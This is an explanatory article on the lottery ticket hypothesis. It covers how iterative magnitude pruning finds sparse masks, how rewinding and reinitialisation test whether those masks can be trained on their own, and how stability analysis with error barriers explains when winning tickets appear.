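# The lottery ticket test: retraining a pruned network's mask to see whether the sparse structure can be trained on its own

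## What the test asks, and the ideas it needs

The lottery ticket test checks whether a small part of an artificial neural network can learn a task without the rest. An experimenter trains the full network, deletes most of its connections, resets the surviving connections to their values from before training, and trains what remains. Frankle and Carbin devised the test at MIT and described it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They wanted to explain why networks seem to need far more connections while they learn than they need afterwards.

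### Weights, training and masks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a picture as input and returns a score for each possible label. The network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming value by the *weight* of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Ordinary training changes the weights but not the units or connections. The network's output is $f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights.

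Researchers usually set a network's weights to random values before training begins. For their experiments on handwritten digits, Frankle and Carbin drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The values are random because two units in the same layer that started with identical weights would keep receiving identical updates and never learn to do different jobs. Frankle recalled in an interview with Scallan (2026), *Embracing empiricism*, that the particular numbers had otherwise seemed unimportant.

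Training adjusts the weights by *gradient descent*. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew, so moving every weight a little way against the gradient lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of training examples instead of the whole set, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. Below, $\theta_0$ denotes the random starting weights, $\theta_k$ the weights after $k$ steps, and $\theta_T$ the weights at the end of training.

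*Pruning* removes connections from a trained network. The commonest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the connections whose trained weights lie closest to zero, on the reasoning that they contribute least. Deleting a connection has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero, so a list of zeros and ones, one entry per weight, is enough to record the result. This list is the *mask*, $m$. A 1 means that the weight survives, a 0 that it stays at zero from then on. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so $m \odot \theta$ is the list of weights with the pruned ones zeroed. *Density* is the fraction of weights that the mask keeps and *sparsity* the fraction it removes; a mask with a density of 5% has a sparsity of 95%. (Usage varies, and Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the fraction kept.)

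This kind of mask leaves gaps scattered throughout the network, so researchers call the method *unstructured* pruning. *Structured* pruning removes whole units or channels, which leaves a narrower network with no gaps. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) notes that structured pruning can speed up a network immediately, while unstructured pruning may save no time on ordinary hardware until a large fraction of the weights is gone. The lottery ticket test still mostly uses unstructured pruning because its purpose is to learn about training, not to save time.

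### The puzzle of 2018

Engineers already knew that trained networks tolerate a great deal of pruning. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, a sparsity of about 93%. Neither network lost accuracy, but both needed further training after the cut. That training made it possible to remove about eight ninths of AlexNet's connections without losing accuracy, compared with about half without it.

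Researchers generally thought that building a sparse network and training it from scratch would not work, although training 138 million weights looks wasteful if 10 million can hold what they learned. Han and colleagues advised keeping the surviving trained weights rather than drawing new ones, because image networks contain "fragile co-adapted features". Gradient descent finds such features when the whole network trains together, but fails to find them again after someone re-initialises a few layers. This was practical advice about compression, based on an earlier finding about partly re-initialised networks. Frankle and Carbin cite this advice as their evidence, and say only that researchers "believe" the smaller networks to be harder to train.

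A network can be large enough to represent a function and still fail to learn it, even on a problem with four data points. The XOR function takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent XOR perfectly, and its weights can be written by hand. But when Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 such networks from random starting weights, only 17.6% reached zero loss. With ten hidden units, 92.9% did.

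### The hypothesis in words and in symbols

Frankle and Carbin proposed that sparse networks usually train poorly because of their initial weights rather than their size. Their *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a randomly initialised, unpruned network contains a subnetwork which, trained on its own from the initial weights it had in the full network, reaches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

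The symbols make the conditions easier to inspect. Draw starting weights $\theta_0$ from some distribution $D$ and train the full network $f(x; \theta_0)$. Let $j$ be the step at which its loss on held-out data is lowest, and $a$ its test accuracy at that step. Now apply a mask $m$ to the same $\theta_0$ and train $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$ in the same way, holding the pruned weights at zero throughout. Call its best step $j'$ and its accuracy there $a'$. The hypothesis is that

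$$\exists\, m \in \{0,1\}^{d} \ \text{ such that } \ a' \ge a, \quad j' \le j, \quad \|m\|_0 \ll d .$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights in the full network and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask, which is the number of weights kept. The condition $a' \ge a$ requires the sparse network to be at least as accurate as the full one, and $j' \le j$ requires it to train at least as quickly. The last condition, that the mask keeps far fewer than $d$ weights, is needed because a mask of all ones would trivially satisfy the other two.

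A *winning ticket* is a mask that meets all three conditions, together with its initial weights. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) write the ticket as this pair in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

The symbol $\exists$ ("there exists") means only that at least one suitable mask exists. A network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ possible masks, too many to try, so the test uses pruning to choose a candidate. If the candidate trains well, the hypothesis holds for that network, but a bad result doesn't refute it, because some other mask might have worked. The procedure also doesn't reduce computation, since the experimenter has to train the full network before knowing which weights to keep. Frankle told Scallan that this makes the method fairly impractical for real applications.

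The strict claim has proved hard to confirm for larger networks. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), sparse networks that reach full accuracy are not known to exist in general at random initialisation, though they do exist after a short period of ordinary training. The broader term *matching subnetwork* covers a masked network that reaches full accuracy when trained from either initialisation or a point early in training. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reserves the term *winning ticket* for subnetworks that start at initialisation.

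### Three ways to train a pruned network again

Suppose training takes a network's four weights from $\theta_0 = (0.2, -0.4, 0.1, -0.3)$ to $\theta_T = (0.9, -0.1, 0.05, -1.2)$. Removing the two trained weights with the smallest magnitudes gives the mask $m = (1, 0, 0, 1)$. This removes the second weight, which had the largest magnitude at the start but shrank during training. The two remaining weights can then be retrained from different choices of starting values.

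| Method | Starting weights | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $m \odot \theta_T$ | (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2) |
| Rewinding to step $k$ | $m \odot \theta_k$ | (0.2, 0, 0, −0.3) for $k = 0$ |
| Random reinitialisation | $m \odot \theta'$, with $\theta'$ newly drawn from $D$ | (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.1), say |

*Fine-tuning* continues training from the surviving trained weights, usually at the small learning rate used at the end of the original training. The AlexNet and VGG-16 results come from fine-tuning. They show that the deleted connections were not needed to represent the learned function, but not whether the sparse network could have learned it on its own, because its starting weights came from training the full network.

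*Rewinding* resets the surviving weights to their values at step $k$ and the learning-rate schedule to the same point. Renda and colleagues define it by the length of the retraining. If the original run lasted $T$ epochs (passes through the data) and retraining is to last $t$, the weights return to their values at epoch $T - t$ and the original schedule resumes from there. When $t = T$, the weights return to their initial values, $\theta_0$. Passing the test from that point means that the sparse structure can learn the task from untrained weights, with the deleted connections absent for the whole run. Passing from a later point is somewhat weaker evidence, because the full network was trained for the first $k$ steps.

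Renda and colleagues also tried *learning rate rewinding*, a hybrid that keeps the final weights but repeats the earlier, larger learning rates. It matched or beat ordinary rewinding on accuracy in every setting they studied, which is a good reason to use it for making a compact network. But it is no better than fine-tuning as evidence about learning from scratch, because both start from trained weights.

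*Random reinitialisation* keeps the mask but replaces the old weights with a new random draw. If the network still reaches full accuracy over several independent draws, the mask is a trainable architecture on its own and doesn't need the particular starting values in $\theta_0$. Frankle and Carbin found that their tickets generally learned more slowly and ended up less accurate after reinitialisation, so they concluded that the starting values matter.

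A pass with the original weights cannot stand in for a pass with new ones, because the mask and the original weights are not independent of each other. Magnitude pruning keeps the connections that ended up large, and which connections end up large depends on where they began. In the four-weight example the first connection survives because it grew from 0.2 to 0.9. Had it begun at −0.3 it might have shrunk, and the mask would have been different. So the first training run fits the mask to one particular $\theta_0$. Retraining from $\theta_0$ then tests the fitted pair:

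- $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$ trains to accuracy $a$, for the one $\theta_0$ that produced $m$;
- $f(x; m \odot \theta')$ trains to accuracy $a$, for typical $\theta'$ drawn from $D$.

Only the lower claim is about the mask alone, and it can be false even when the upper one is true. Frankle's thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describes its trainable subnetworks as relying on structure and initialisation together. How much each contributes seems to vary. Kuhn and colleagues ran the test on three image classifiers, using both ordinary versions and Bayesian ones, which store a probability distribution for each weight. They found that the models depended on the mask and the initial weights to differing degrees.

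### The conjecture about ordinary training

The lottery metaphor suggests an account of how the full network learns, in which gradient descent picks out and trains one winning ticket among many, and the other connections hardly matter. Frankle and Carbin made this account part of the hypothesis in the first version of their paper, writing that a large network trains successfully because one of its subnetworks "lucked into an initialization amenable to optimization". In the later version, they hypothesize only that a trainable subnetwork exists. They conjecture that SGD "seeks out and trains" such a subnetwork, but say they do not show this empirically.

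Readers have often confused the hypothesis with the conjecture. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum explainer, notes that people commonly call the conjecture by the hypothesis's name, and does the same itself. It still accepts that the original experiments do not imply a popular summary, that training reinforces a subnetwork already decent at the task and weakens the rest.

The conjecture would explain why large networks are easier to train. A layer of ten units contains 45 pairs, and five of those pairs can be chosen with no unit in common, which makes them independent draws. If each has the 17.6% success rate of two-unit XOR networks, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the five is a good start. Counting the overlapping pairs would raise that figure towards the 92.9% that Frankle and Carbin observed. But these figures also fit other explanations, such as ten units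 working together in ways that no pair could.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives better evidence, using a task called sparse parity. The network receives many bits, only a few of them relevant, and must work out whether an odd number of the relevant ones are on. The researchers trained a layer of 100 units, kept the five with the largest weights, and reset those weights to their initial values. When trained alone, the five started with poor accuracy but improved quickly, which the large majority of random subnetworks of the same size did not. Wider layers are more likely to contain such lucky units, so on this task at least, increasing the width does provide more winning tickets.

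The test leaves the conjecture open because it trains the subnetwork only in isolation. During the first training run, the same connections received different updates, since the gradient for each weight depends on the rest of the network. John Wentworth's objection, reported in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, is that these other connections keep the units of a would-be dog detector from responding to dogs before pruning, so nothing leads gradient descent to favour them. On his view, pruning is itself a form of optimisation that creates the good subnetwork instead of uncovering it. Wentworth was arguing about subnetworks that perform well without any training, and his objection has less force against tickets that only start in a trainable state.

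Settling the matter requires looking inside the first training run. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, did this for small networks that compute Boolean formulae, where they could read off which combination of inputs each hidden unit detects. Some units started close to a useful pattern, and training completed it. Other starts that looked just as promising failed to develop, mostly on units that already had many competing patterns, and some patterns emerged from weak early signs. This is a kind of selection, but the outcome depends on the surrounding network as well as on a lucky start.

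Bebchuk and Shavit also compared the finished networks. A ticket that kept half of the first layer's weights, retrained from initialisation, nearly matched the full network's accuracy (0.767 against 0.771). It reproduced only about 53% of the full network's patterns on the same units, compared with 20% for a random mask of equal density. The ticket had therefore learned a partly different internal solution, though they claim this only for small Boolean networks.

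## Making the mask by iterative magnitude pruning

The four-weight example removed half the weights at once. Frankle and Carbin mostly removed a fifth of the surviving weights at a time, repeating the whole cycle until few were left. This is called *iterative magnitude pruning*, or IMP, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes it as the primary method for finding winning tickets.

### The procedure

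1. Draw random starting weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy. Set every entry of the mask $m$ to 1.
2. Train the network from $m \odot \theta_0$ for the full schedule, holding the removed weights at zero.
3. Rank the surviving weights by their absolute value at the end of training. Change the mask entries of the smallest 20% from 1 to 0.
4. Put the remaining weights back to their saved values in $\theta_0$. (Many later experiments restore values from a step $k$ shortly after the start instead.)
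5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the mask reaches the density wanted. The test then trains $m \odot \theta_0$ once more.

A removed weight can drift away from zero even when its gradient is blocked, because many optimisers have momentum, which keeps moving a weight in the direction of its earlier updates. Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, therefore reapply the mask after every training step.

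Here is one round on an invented layer of ten weights:

| Weight | Initial value | Trained value | Mask | Next round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.31 | −0.04 | 0 | removed |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.22 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −0.38 | 1 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 | removed |
| 7 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 1 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.24 |
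| 9 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 1 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.08 |

Pruning removes weights 2 and 6, which have the smallest absolute values after training, 0.04 and 0.07. Weight 2 was the largest of the ten before training. Weight 6 more than tripled during training but started so small that it still ranked ninth. The remaining eight weights return to their initial values, including weight 3, which had changed from positive to negative during training. Only the mask carries over to the next round.

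In the second round the eight weights train without the other two, so they will generally end at different values, and a weight that was safe in the first round may now rank last. (Twenty per cent of eight is 1.6 weights. Real layers are usually large enough for the rounding not to matter.)

An experimenter could also postpone step 4 until the end, letting each round continue from the trained weights and restoring $\theta_0$ only once the mask is finished. Frankle and Carbin compared the two versions on four small image classifiers. Resetting in every round gave tickets that stayed accurate and quick to train at lower densities. This makes sense if the mask is meant to suit $\theta_0$, because every round then ranks the weights by their magnitudes after training from $\theta_0$. Resetting also means that an eleven-round mask is fitted to the same starting weights eleven times instead of once.

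### How quickly the density falls

Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so the density after $n$ rounds is $0.8^n$. That gives 51.2% after 3 rounds, 21.0% after 7, 10.7% after 10 and 8.6% after 11. Each round also removes fewer weights than the one before, from 20% of the original weights in the first round to about 2% in the eleventh.

To remove a fraction $P$ of the weights in $n$ equal rounds, let $r$ be the fraction of survivors to remove each time. The weights left at the end are then

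$$(1 - r)^n = 1 - P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}.$$

Removing 90% of the weights in ten rounds requires $r = 20.6\%$ per round. Removing them in three requires 53.6%. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) used this higher rate on a large network to keep IMP's compute manageable.

The 2019 version of Frankle and Carbin's paper gives a different formula, in which pruning $p\%$ of the weights over $n$ rounds means pruning $p^{1/n}\%$ of the surviving weights in each round. With $p$ as the fraction removed, a 90% cut in ten rounds would mean removing $0.9^{1/10}$, or 99%, in every round. The expression is correct if $p$ is the fraction *kept*. Keeping 10% overall means keeping $0.1^{1/10}$, or 79.4%, in each round.

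Pruning 20% of the remaining weights per round is a compromise between accuracy at low density and the number of rounds. Frankle and Carbin tried several rates on Lenet, a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and about 266,000 weights, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Rates of 10% and 20% maintained accuracy down to lower densities than rates of 40% and above. The 10% rate did slightly better than 20%, but it needs about 21 rounds to reach a density of 11%, compared with 10 rounds at 20%.

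### One cut or many

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights after a single training run. Frankle and Carbin compared it with IMP on Lenet, averaging five trials of each. One-shot masks with their original weights were more accurate than the full network at every density from 95% down to 5.17%, but they reached their lowest validation loss sooner only at densities between 67.5% and 17.6%. A winning ticket must match the full network in both accuracy and training speed, so on this evidence the smallest one-shot ticket kept 17.6% of the weights, or about 47,000. The IMP tickets still matched the full network on both measures at 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights.

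A likely reason is that one-shot pruning ranks the weights only once, after training the full network. IMP ranks the remaining weights again after each cut, once they have been trained without the removed ones.

The advantage may not extend to every network. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) found that one-shot masks did as well as IMP masks in networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Lenet has no such shortcuts, so this finding seems to conflict with the Lenet result. Ma and colleagues used deeper networks and only training recipes that brought the full network close to its best accuracy, which may partly explain the difference.

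In a newer comparison, *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) pruned image classifiers and a small language model. They found that one-shot pruning was generally better below a sparsity of about 80% and iterative pruning was better above it. On a ResNet image classifier (a network with residual connections), this held even when both methods had the same total number of retraining epochs. On the language model, however, one-shot pruning hurt performance after removing only 10–20% of the weights. Janusz and colleagues fine-tuned the surviving weights without rewinding them, so their results are only indirect evidence about the lottery ticket test.

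Their experiments do support one detail of IMP, which is removing a fixed share of the *surviving* weights at each step. In most cases, this gave better accuracy than removing a fixed share of the original weights. With steps of 10% of the original weights, the cut from 20% density to 10% removes half of the remaining weights, when the network is least able to lose them.

### Ranking within layers or across them

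The ten-weight example ranked the weights within one layer. *Layerwise* pruning does this separately in every layer, so the experimenter sets the rate at which each layer is pruned. *Global* pruning ranks the surviving weights of all layers together and applies a single threshold, so some layers lose far more than others.

The choice matters most when layers differ greatly in size. Frankle and Carbin used a version of VGG-19 with 20 million weights to classify CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Its first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and its last has 2.35 million. At a uniform density of 1.5%, the last layer would keep about 35,000 weights and the first only 26. Since the first layer has 64 filters, more than half of them would have no input left.

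Frankle and Carbin conjecture that small layers become bottlenecks in this way, and the results are consistent with that. With the same training recipe, layerwise pruning found winning tickets in VGG-19 down to a density of 6.9%, and global pruning down to 1.5%. Reaching these densities takes 12 and 19 rounds respectively when each round removes 20% of the remaining weights. The gap was smaller for a residual network whose layers vary less in size.

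Global pruning can remove every weight in a layer because it applies a single threshold to the whole network. Arora and Teuscher describe this as a common failure when one-shot methods prune to very high sparsity. In their experiments on two image classifiers, IMP and the other non-random methods they examined all kept a large share of the weights in the first and last layers.

Layerwise pruning can also avoid the bottleneck if the experimenter prunes the small layers more slowly. Lenet's output layer has only 1,000 weights, and Frankle and Carbin found that pruning it stopped helping much earlier than pruning the rest, so they cut it by 10% per round instead of 20%. This is why they report densities of 51.3% and 21.1% for Lenet, where $0.8^3$ and $0.8^7$ would give 51.2% and 21.0%. In VGG-19 they did not prune the output layer. They also pruned convolutional layers by only 10% per round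 in two small networks where those layers held few of the weights.

### Other rules for choosing the weights

The evidence so far doesn't show that trained size is the right way to rank weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) tested it against eight other rules. The experiments ran IMP on Lenet and on three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, five times for each rule, and changed only the score used to choose which weights to keep. Each score depends on a weight's initial value $w_0$ and its trained value $w_T$, and the weights with the highest scores are kept.

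| Rule | Score | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Large final | $\lvert w_T \rvert$ | Could match the full network |
| Small final | $-\lvert w_T \rvert$ | Worse than random |
| Large initial | $\lvert w_0 \rvert$ | No reliable gain over random |
| Small initial | $-\lvert w_0 \rvert$ | Worse than random |
| Large initial and final | $\min(c\lvert w_T \rvert, \lvert w_0 \rvert)$ | Could match the full network |
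| Small initial and final | $-\max(c\lvert w_T \rvert, \lvert w_0 \rvert)$ | Worse than random |
| Magnitude increase | $\lvert w_T \rvert - \lvert w_0 \rvert$ | Could match the full network |
| Movement | $\lvert w_T - w_0 \rvert$ | Could match the full network |
| Random | 0 for every weight, ties broken at random | Baseline |

The factor $c$ puts initial and trained values on a comparable scale. "Large final" is the ordinary magnitude rule.

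The rules can remove different weights from the same layer. In the ten-weight layer, the magnitude rule removed weights 2 and 6. The magnitude-increase rule would remove 2 and 7, which both shrank, and keep 6 because it grew. The movement rule would remove 6 and 7, which hardly changed, and keep 2 because it moved a long way, although towards zero.

Magnitude increase did as well as the standard rule overall, and slightly better on two of the convolutional networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), an Uber blog post by the same researchers, suggests that masks work well when they set to zero the weights that training was already moving toward zero, which both rules tend to do. This explanation fits less well with the success of the movement rule, which can keep a weight that has shrunk a lot.

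The large-initial rule fails, and it is the only "large" rule that needs no training. Frankle and Carbin had tried something similar on Lenet, removing the weights with the smallest *initial* values before training. Those networks did even worse than IMP masks with new random weights. So a good mask contains something learned in training, though several ways of choosing the mask from the trained weights work about equally well, at least in small networks.

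### What the mask costs

IMP takes a lot of compute because every round is a complete training run. Ma and colleagues count 11 rounds to reach about 90% sparsity. At 160 epochs per round, that makes 1,760 epochs before the test run, which adds another 160. A one-shot mask would need 160 epochs before the same test.

Training in each round after the first also tests the mask from the previous round, so 11 rounds produce results for ten intermediate densities. An experimenter who wants to know how far a network can shrink, and not only whether it passes at 90%, would need most of those runs anyway.

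Still, the amount of computation required has limited what researchers could study. For each experiment on their residual network, Frankle and Carbin trained networks 15 to 30 times in a row, and they shortened the usual schedule from 64,000 steps to 30,000 to make that possible. Their paper did not include experiments on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Pruning gradually within a single training run takes less compute. Qureshi and colleagues raise the sparsity a little after every epoch, using a global threshold, and never let a removed weight return. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.12% on CIFAR-10 at a sparsity of 72.9%, which they compare with 90.5% for Frankle and Carbin's tickets. The comparison is misleading because Frankle and Carbin's "Resnet-18" had 20 layers and 271,000 weights (most researchers would call it ResNet-20), while the standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million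 weights. More importantly for the lottery ticket test, Qureshi and colleagues never retrain the finished mask from earlier weights, so their result has the same limits as fine-tuning.

### Learning the mask while the weights stay frozen

Arora and Teuscher's Concrete Ticket Search, published in December 2025, searches for the mask directly by gradient descent, without first training the weights to completion. They argue that quick methods which score each weight separately make mistakes because weights depend on one another, so removing two weights may do harm even if removing either one alone would not.

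The search starts from a network trained in the ordinary way for a short period, and freezes its weights. Each weight $j$ then gets a probability $q_j$ of staying in the network, initially equal to the target density. The search adjusts these probabilities.

A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, since an entry cannot change by a small amount. Arora and Teuscher therefore use a soft mask, with entries between 0 and 1:

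$$s_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(q_j) + \varepsilon_j}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and $\sigma$ is its inverse, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The random noise $\varepsilon_j$ gives each step a different mask. A smaller $\tau$ pushes the entries closer to 0 or 1, and the experiments use $\tau = 2/3$.

At each step, the method multiplies the frozen weights by the soft mask and runs a batch of images through the resulting network. In its best version, it compares the outputs with those of the unpruned network using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Gradient descent adjusts the mask probabilities to reduce this divergence. A second loss term lowers the average probability whenever it exceeds the target density, and the method keeps rescaling this term so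 that the two have about equal influence. At the end, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities, which gives a mask of zeros and ones, and trains the masked network from the frozen values.

On ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10, at a density of 1.44%, this method reached 80.26% accuracy in 320 epochs, including 160 for the search and 160 for training. With only 20 epochs of search, it reached 79.04%. IMP with rewinding reached 80.90% but took 3,058 epochs, including the final run.

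The balance between the two methods shifts with sparsity. The times below cover both finding the mask and training it:

| Network | Sparsity | Concrete Ticket Search | IMP with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 98.2% | 81.7% in 7.9 minutes | 83.5% in 78.7 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 99.3% | 74.0% in 7.9 minutes | 68.3% in 95.2 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 99.7% | 58.8% in 7.9 minutes | 55.7% in 108.3 minutes |
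| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 90.0% | 66.3% in 20.7 hours | 71.3% in 35.2 hours |

IMP takes longer at higher sparsity because it needs more rounds, whereas the search reaches any density directly in the same time. On ResNet-50, Arora and Teuscher had to run IMP with cuts of 53.6% per round, so its accuracy there may understate what the usual 20% would achieve, though cuts of 20% would also have taken much longer.

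None of the networks in the table is a matching subnetwork. The full ResNet-20 reaches 92.12% accuracy and the full ResNet-50 reaches 74.77%, so the search overtakes IMP only where both methods have lost a lot of accuracy. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that the search cannot equal IMP at the densities where IMP loses no accuracy, which are the ones where a network can pass the lottery ticket test. The search's masks also depend on the weights they were fitted to, since shuffling the mask or drawing new weights lowers the accuracy.

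## Choosing which earlier weights to restore

In step 4 of IMP, Frankle and Carbin reset the surviving weights to their initial values. This worked on Lenet, but on deeper networks with ordinary learning rates, the resulting masks trained no better than random ones. They found winning tickets in those networks only after lowering the learning rate or raising it gradually at the start of training (*warmup*).

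Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, left the recipe alone and changed the restart. They saved the weights at a step $k$ soon after training began, and rewound to those values in every round. They revised the hypothesis to fit. If the full network reaches accuracy $a$ in $T$ steps, then there exist an early step $k \ll T$ and a mask $m$ that keeps few weights, such that

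$$f(x; m \odot \theta_k) \ \text{ trains to accuracy } \ a' \ge a \ \text{ in at most } \ T - k \ \text{ steps.}$$

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 mask with a density of 16.7% reached 87.7% accuracy when trained from its initial weights. Random masks with the same number of weights in each layer did equally well, while the full network reached 90.5%. When the weights were restored from step 500 instead, the masked network outperformed the full one. For VGG-19 at a density of 2.2%, restoring weights from only 100 steps into training was enough.

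The method also worked on ImageNet, where IMP from step 0 had found no subnetwork that matched the full network. One-shot masks that kept 30% of ResNet-50's weights matched the full network once the restart point reached epoch 4 of 90. The restart point had to be at least epoch 6 of 171 for Inception-v3, also at 30%, and epoch 10 of 150 for SqueezeNet, at 50%. SqueezeNet could not learn at all if the restart point was too early. With repeated rounds of pruning and a restart at epoch 6, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy with 20% of its weights.

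Accuracy also fell in many cases when the restored weights came from the latest values of $k$, probably because only $T - k$ steps remained for the network to recover from pruning.

### From distance to error barriers

Frankle and colleagues suspected that a few hundred steps matter so much because a sparse network might be especially sensitive to SGD noise at the start of training. This noise is the randomness in the order of the training examples and in the crops and flips applied to them. To check, they trained the same masked network twice from the same weights, with different data orders, and measured the distance between the two sets of final weights.

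For ResNet-20 at $k = 0$, that distance was 66.4 with an IMP mask and 66.7 with a random mask. At a lower learning rate, where IMP does find winning tickets, it was 7.1 with the IMP mask and 28.9 with the random one. So the masks that trained well were the ones whose copies ended close together. Under the standard recipe, when the copies restarted from a later point in training, they ended closer together and accuracy rose.

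Distance is hard to interpret, however. Two networks can have quite different weights and still belong to the same broad region of low error, or have similar weights with a ridge of high error between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, therefore looked at the error along the line between the two networks. The researchers now direct readers to this paper in place of the 2019 one. Their analysis of a network at step $k$ runs as follows:

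1. Train the full network for $k$ steps and save $\theta_k$. To analyse a masked network, apply the mask to these weights.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with different data orders and different random augmentation. Call the final weights $\theta_T^1$ and $\theta_T^2$.
3. Mix the two sets of weights in 30 evenly spaced proportions, from all of one to all of the other. Measure the error of each mixture without training it.
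4. Take the highest error on this line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

The result is the *error barrier*. With $E(\theta)$ for the error of a network with weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ for the mixing proportion,

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha\,\theta_T^1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T^2\big) \;-\; \frac{E(\theta_T^1) + E(\theta_T^2)}{2}.$$

A network is *stable* at step $k$ if $B$ is below 2 percentage points, which allows for measurement noise. Suppose the two copies have errors of 8% and 9%. If the worst mixture has an error of 9.5%, the barrier is 1 point and the network is stable. If the worst mixture does no better than guessing among ten classes, its error is 90% and the barrier is 81.5 points. The published figures average nine comparisons, three for each of three random initialisations.

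The test can separate the two cases only if the line is straight. Earlier research had found curved paths of constant error between networks trained from entirely different initial weights, so finding a low-error path of any shape would do little to tell the cases apart.

The measurements also support the concern about distance. Two copies of the full ResNet-20 that train separately from step 2,000 end with almost no barrier between them, even though they are more than half as far apart as the network travels over all of training.

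Copies made at a later step have less training left, so they might stay closer together only because they have less time to drift apart. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training every pair of copies for the full $T$ steps and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first analysis.

### Accuracy and stability at step 0

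The table gives accuracies from the 2020 paper for masks with weights from $k = 0$. For each network, the density is the lowest at which Frankle and colleagues had found a matching subnetwork at any $k$. The last two columns are controls, one for the same mask with new random weights and one for a random mask of the same density.

| Network | Density | Full network | IMP mask, original weights | IMP mask, new weights | Random mask |
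|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet (MNIST) | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20, standard | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | 8.6% | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| VGG-16, standard | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 30% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

Lenet passes the test, and so does ResNet-20 at the low learning rate, although the full ResNet-20 it has to match is less accurate at that rate. In both cases, the masked network does clearly better with its original weights than with new ones. Under the standard recipe, ResNet-20's masked network falls 3.2 points short of the full network, and neither the mask nor the original weights help.

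Frankle and colleagues describe the failing masks as no more accurate than the controls. This is fair for ResNet-20, and nearly so for ResNet-50, where the differences are well under a point. It is too strong for VGG-16, whose IMP mask beats a random mask by about 1.5 points with either set of weights. In VGG-16, the mask itself helps somewhat, but the original initial weights add nothing, and neither version comes close to the full network's accuracy.

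The stability analysis divides the networks in the same way. The IMP-masked versions of LeNet and of ResNet-20 trained at a low learning rate are stable at step 0. The other three networks are not, and error rises steeply along the line between their copies.

### Accuracy and stability at later steps

Restarting from later weights fixes both failures at about the same point in training. The next table shows when each network first becomes stable under its standard recipe. The masked networks have the densities given above, with Inception-v3 at 30%.

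| Network | Full network becomes stable | IMP-masked network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 | Step 500 |
| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 of 90 | Epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 of 171 | Epoch 6 |

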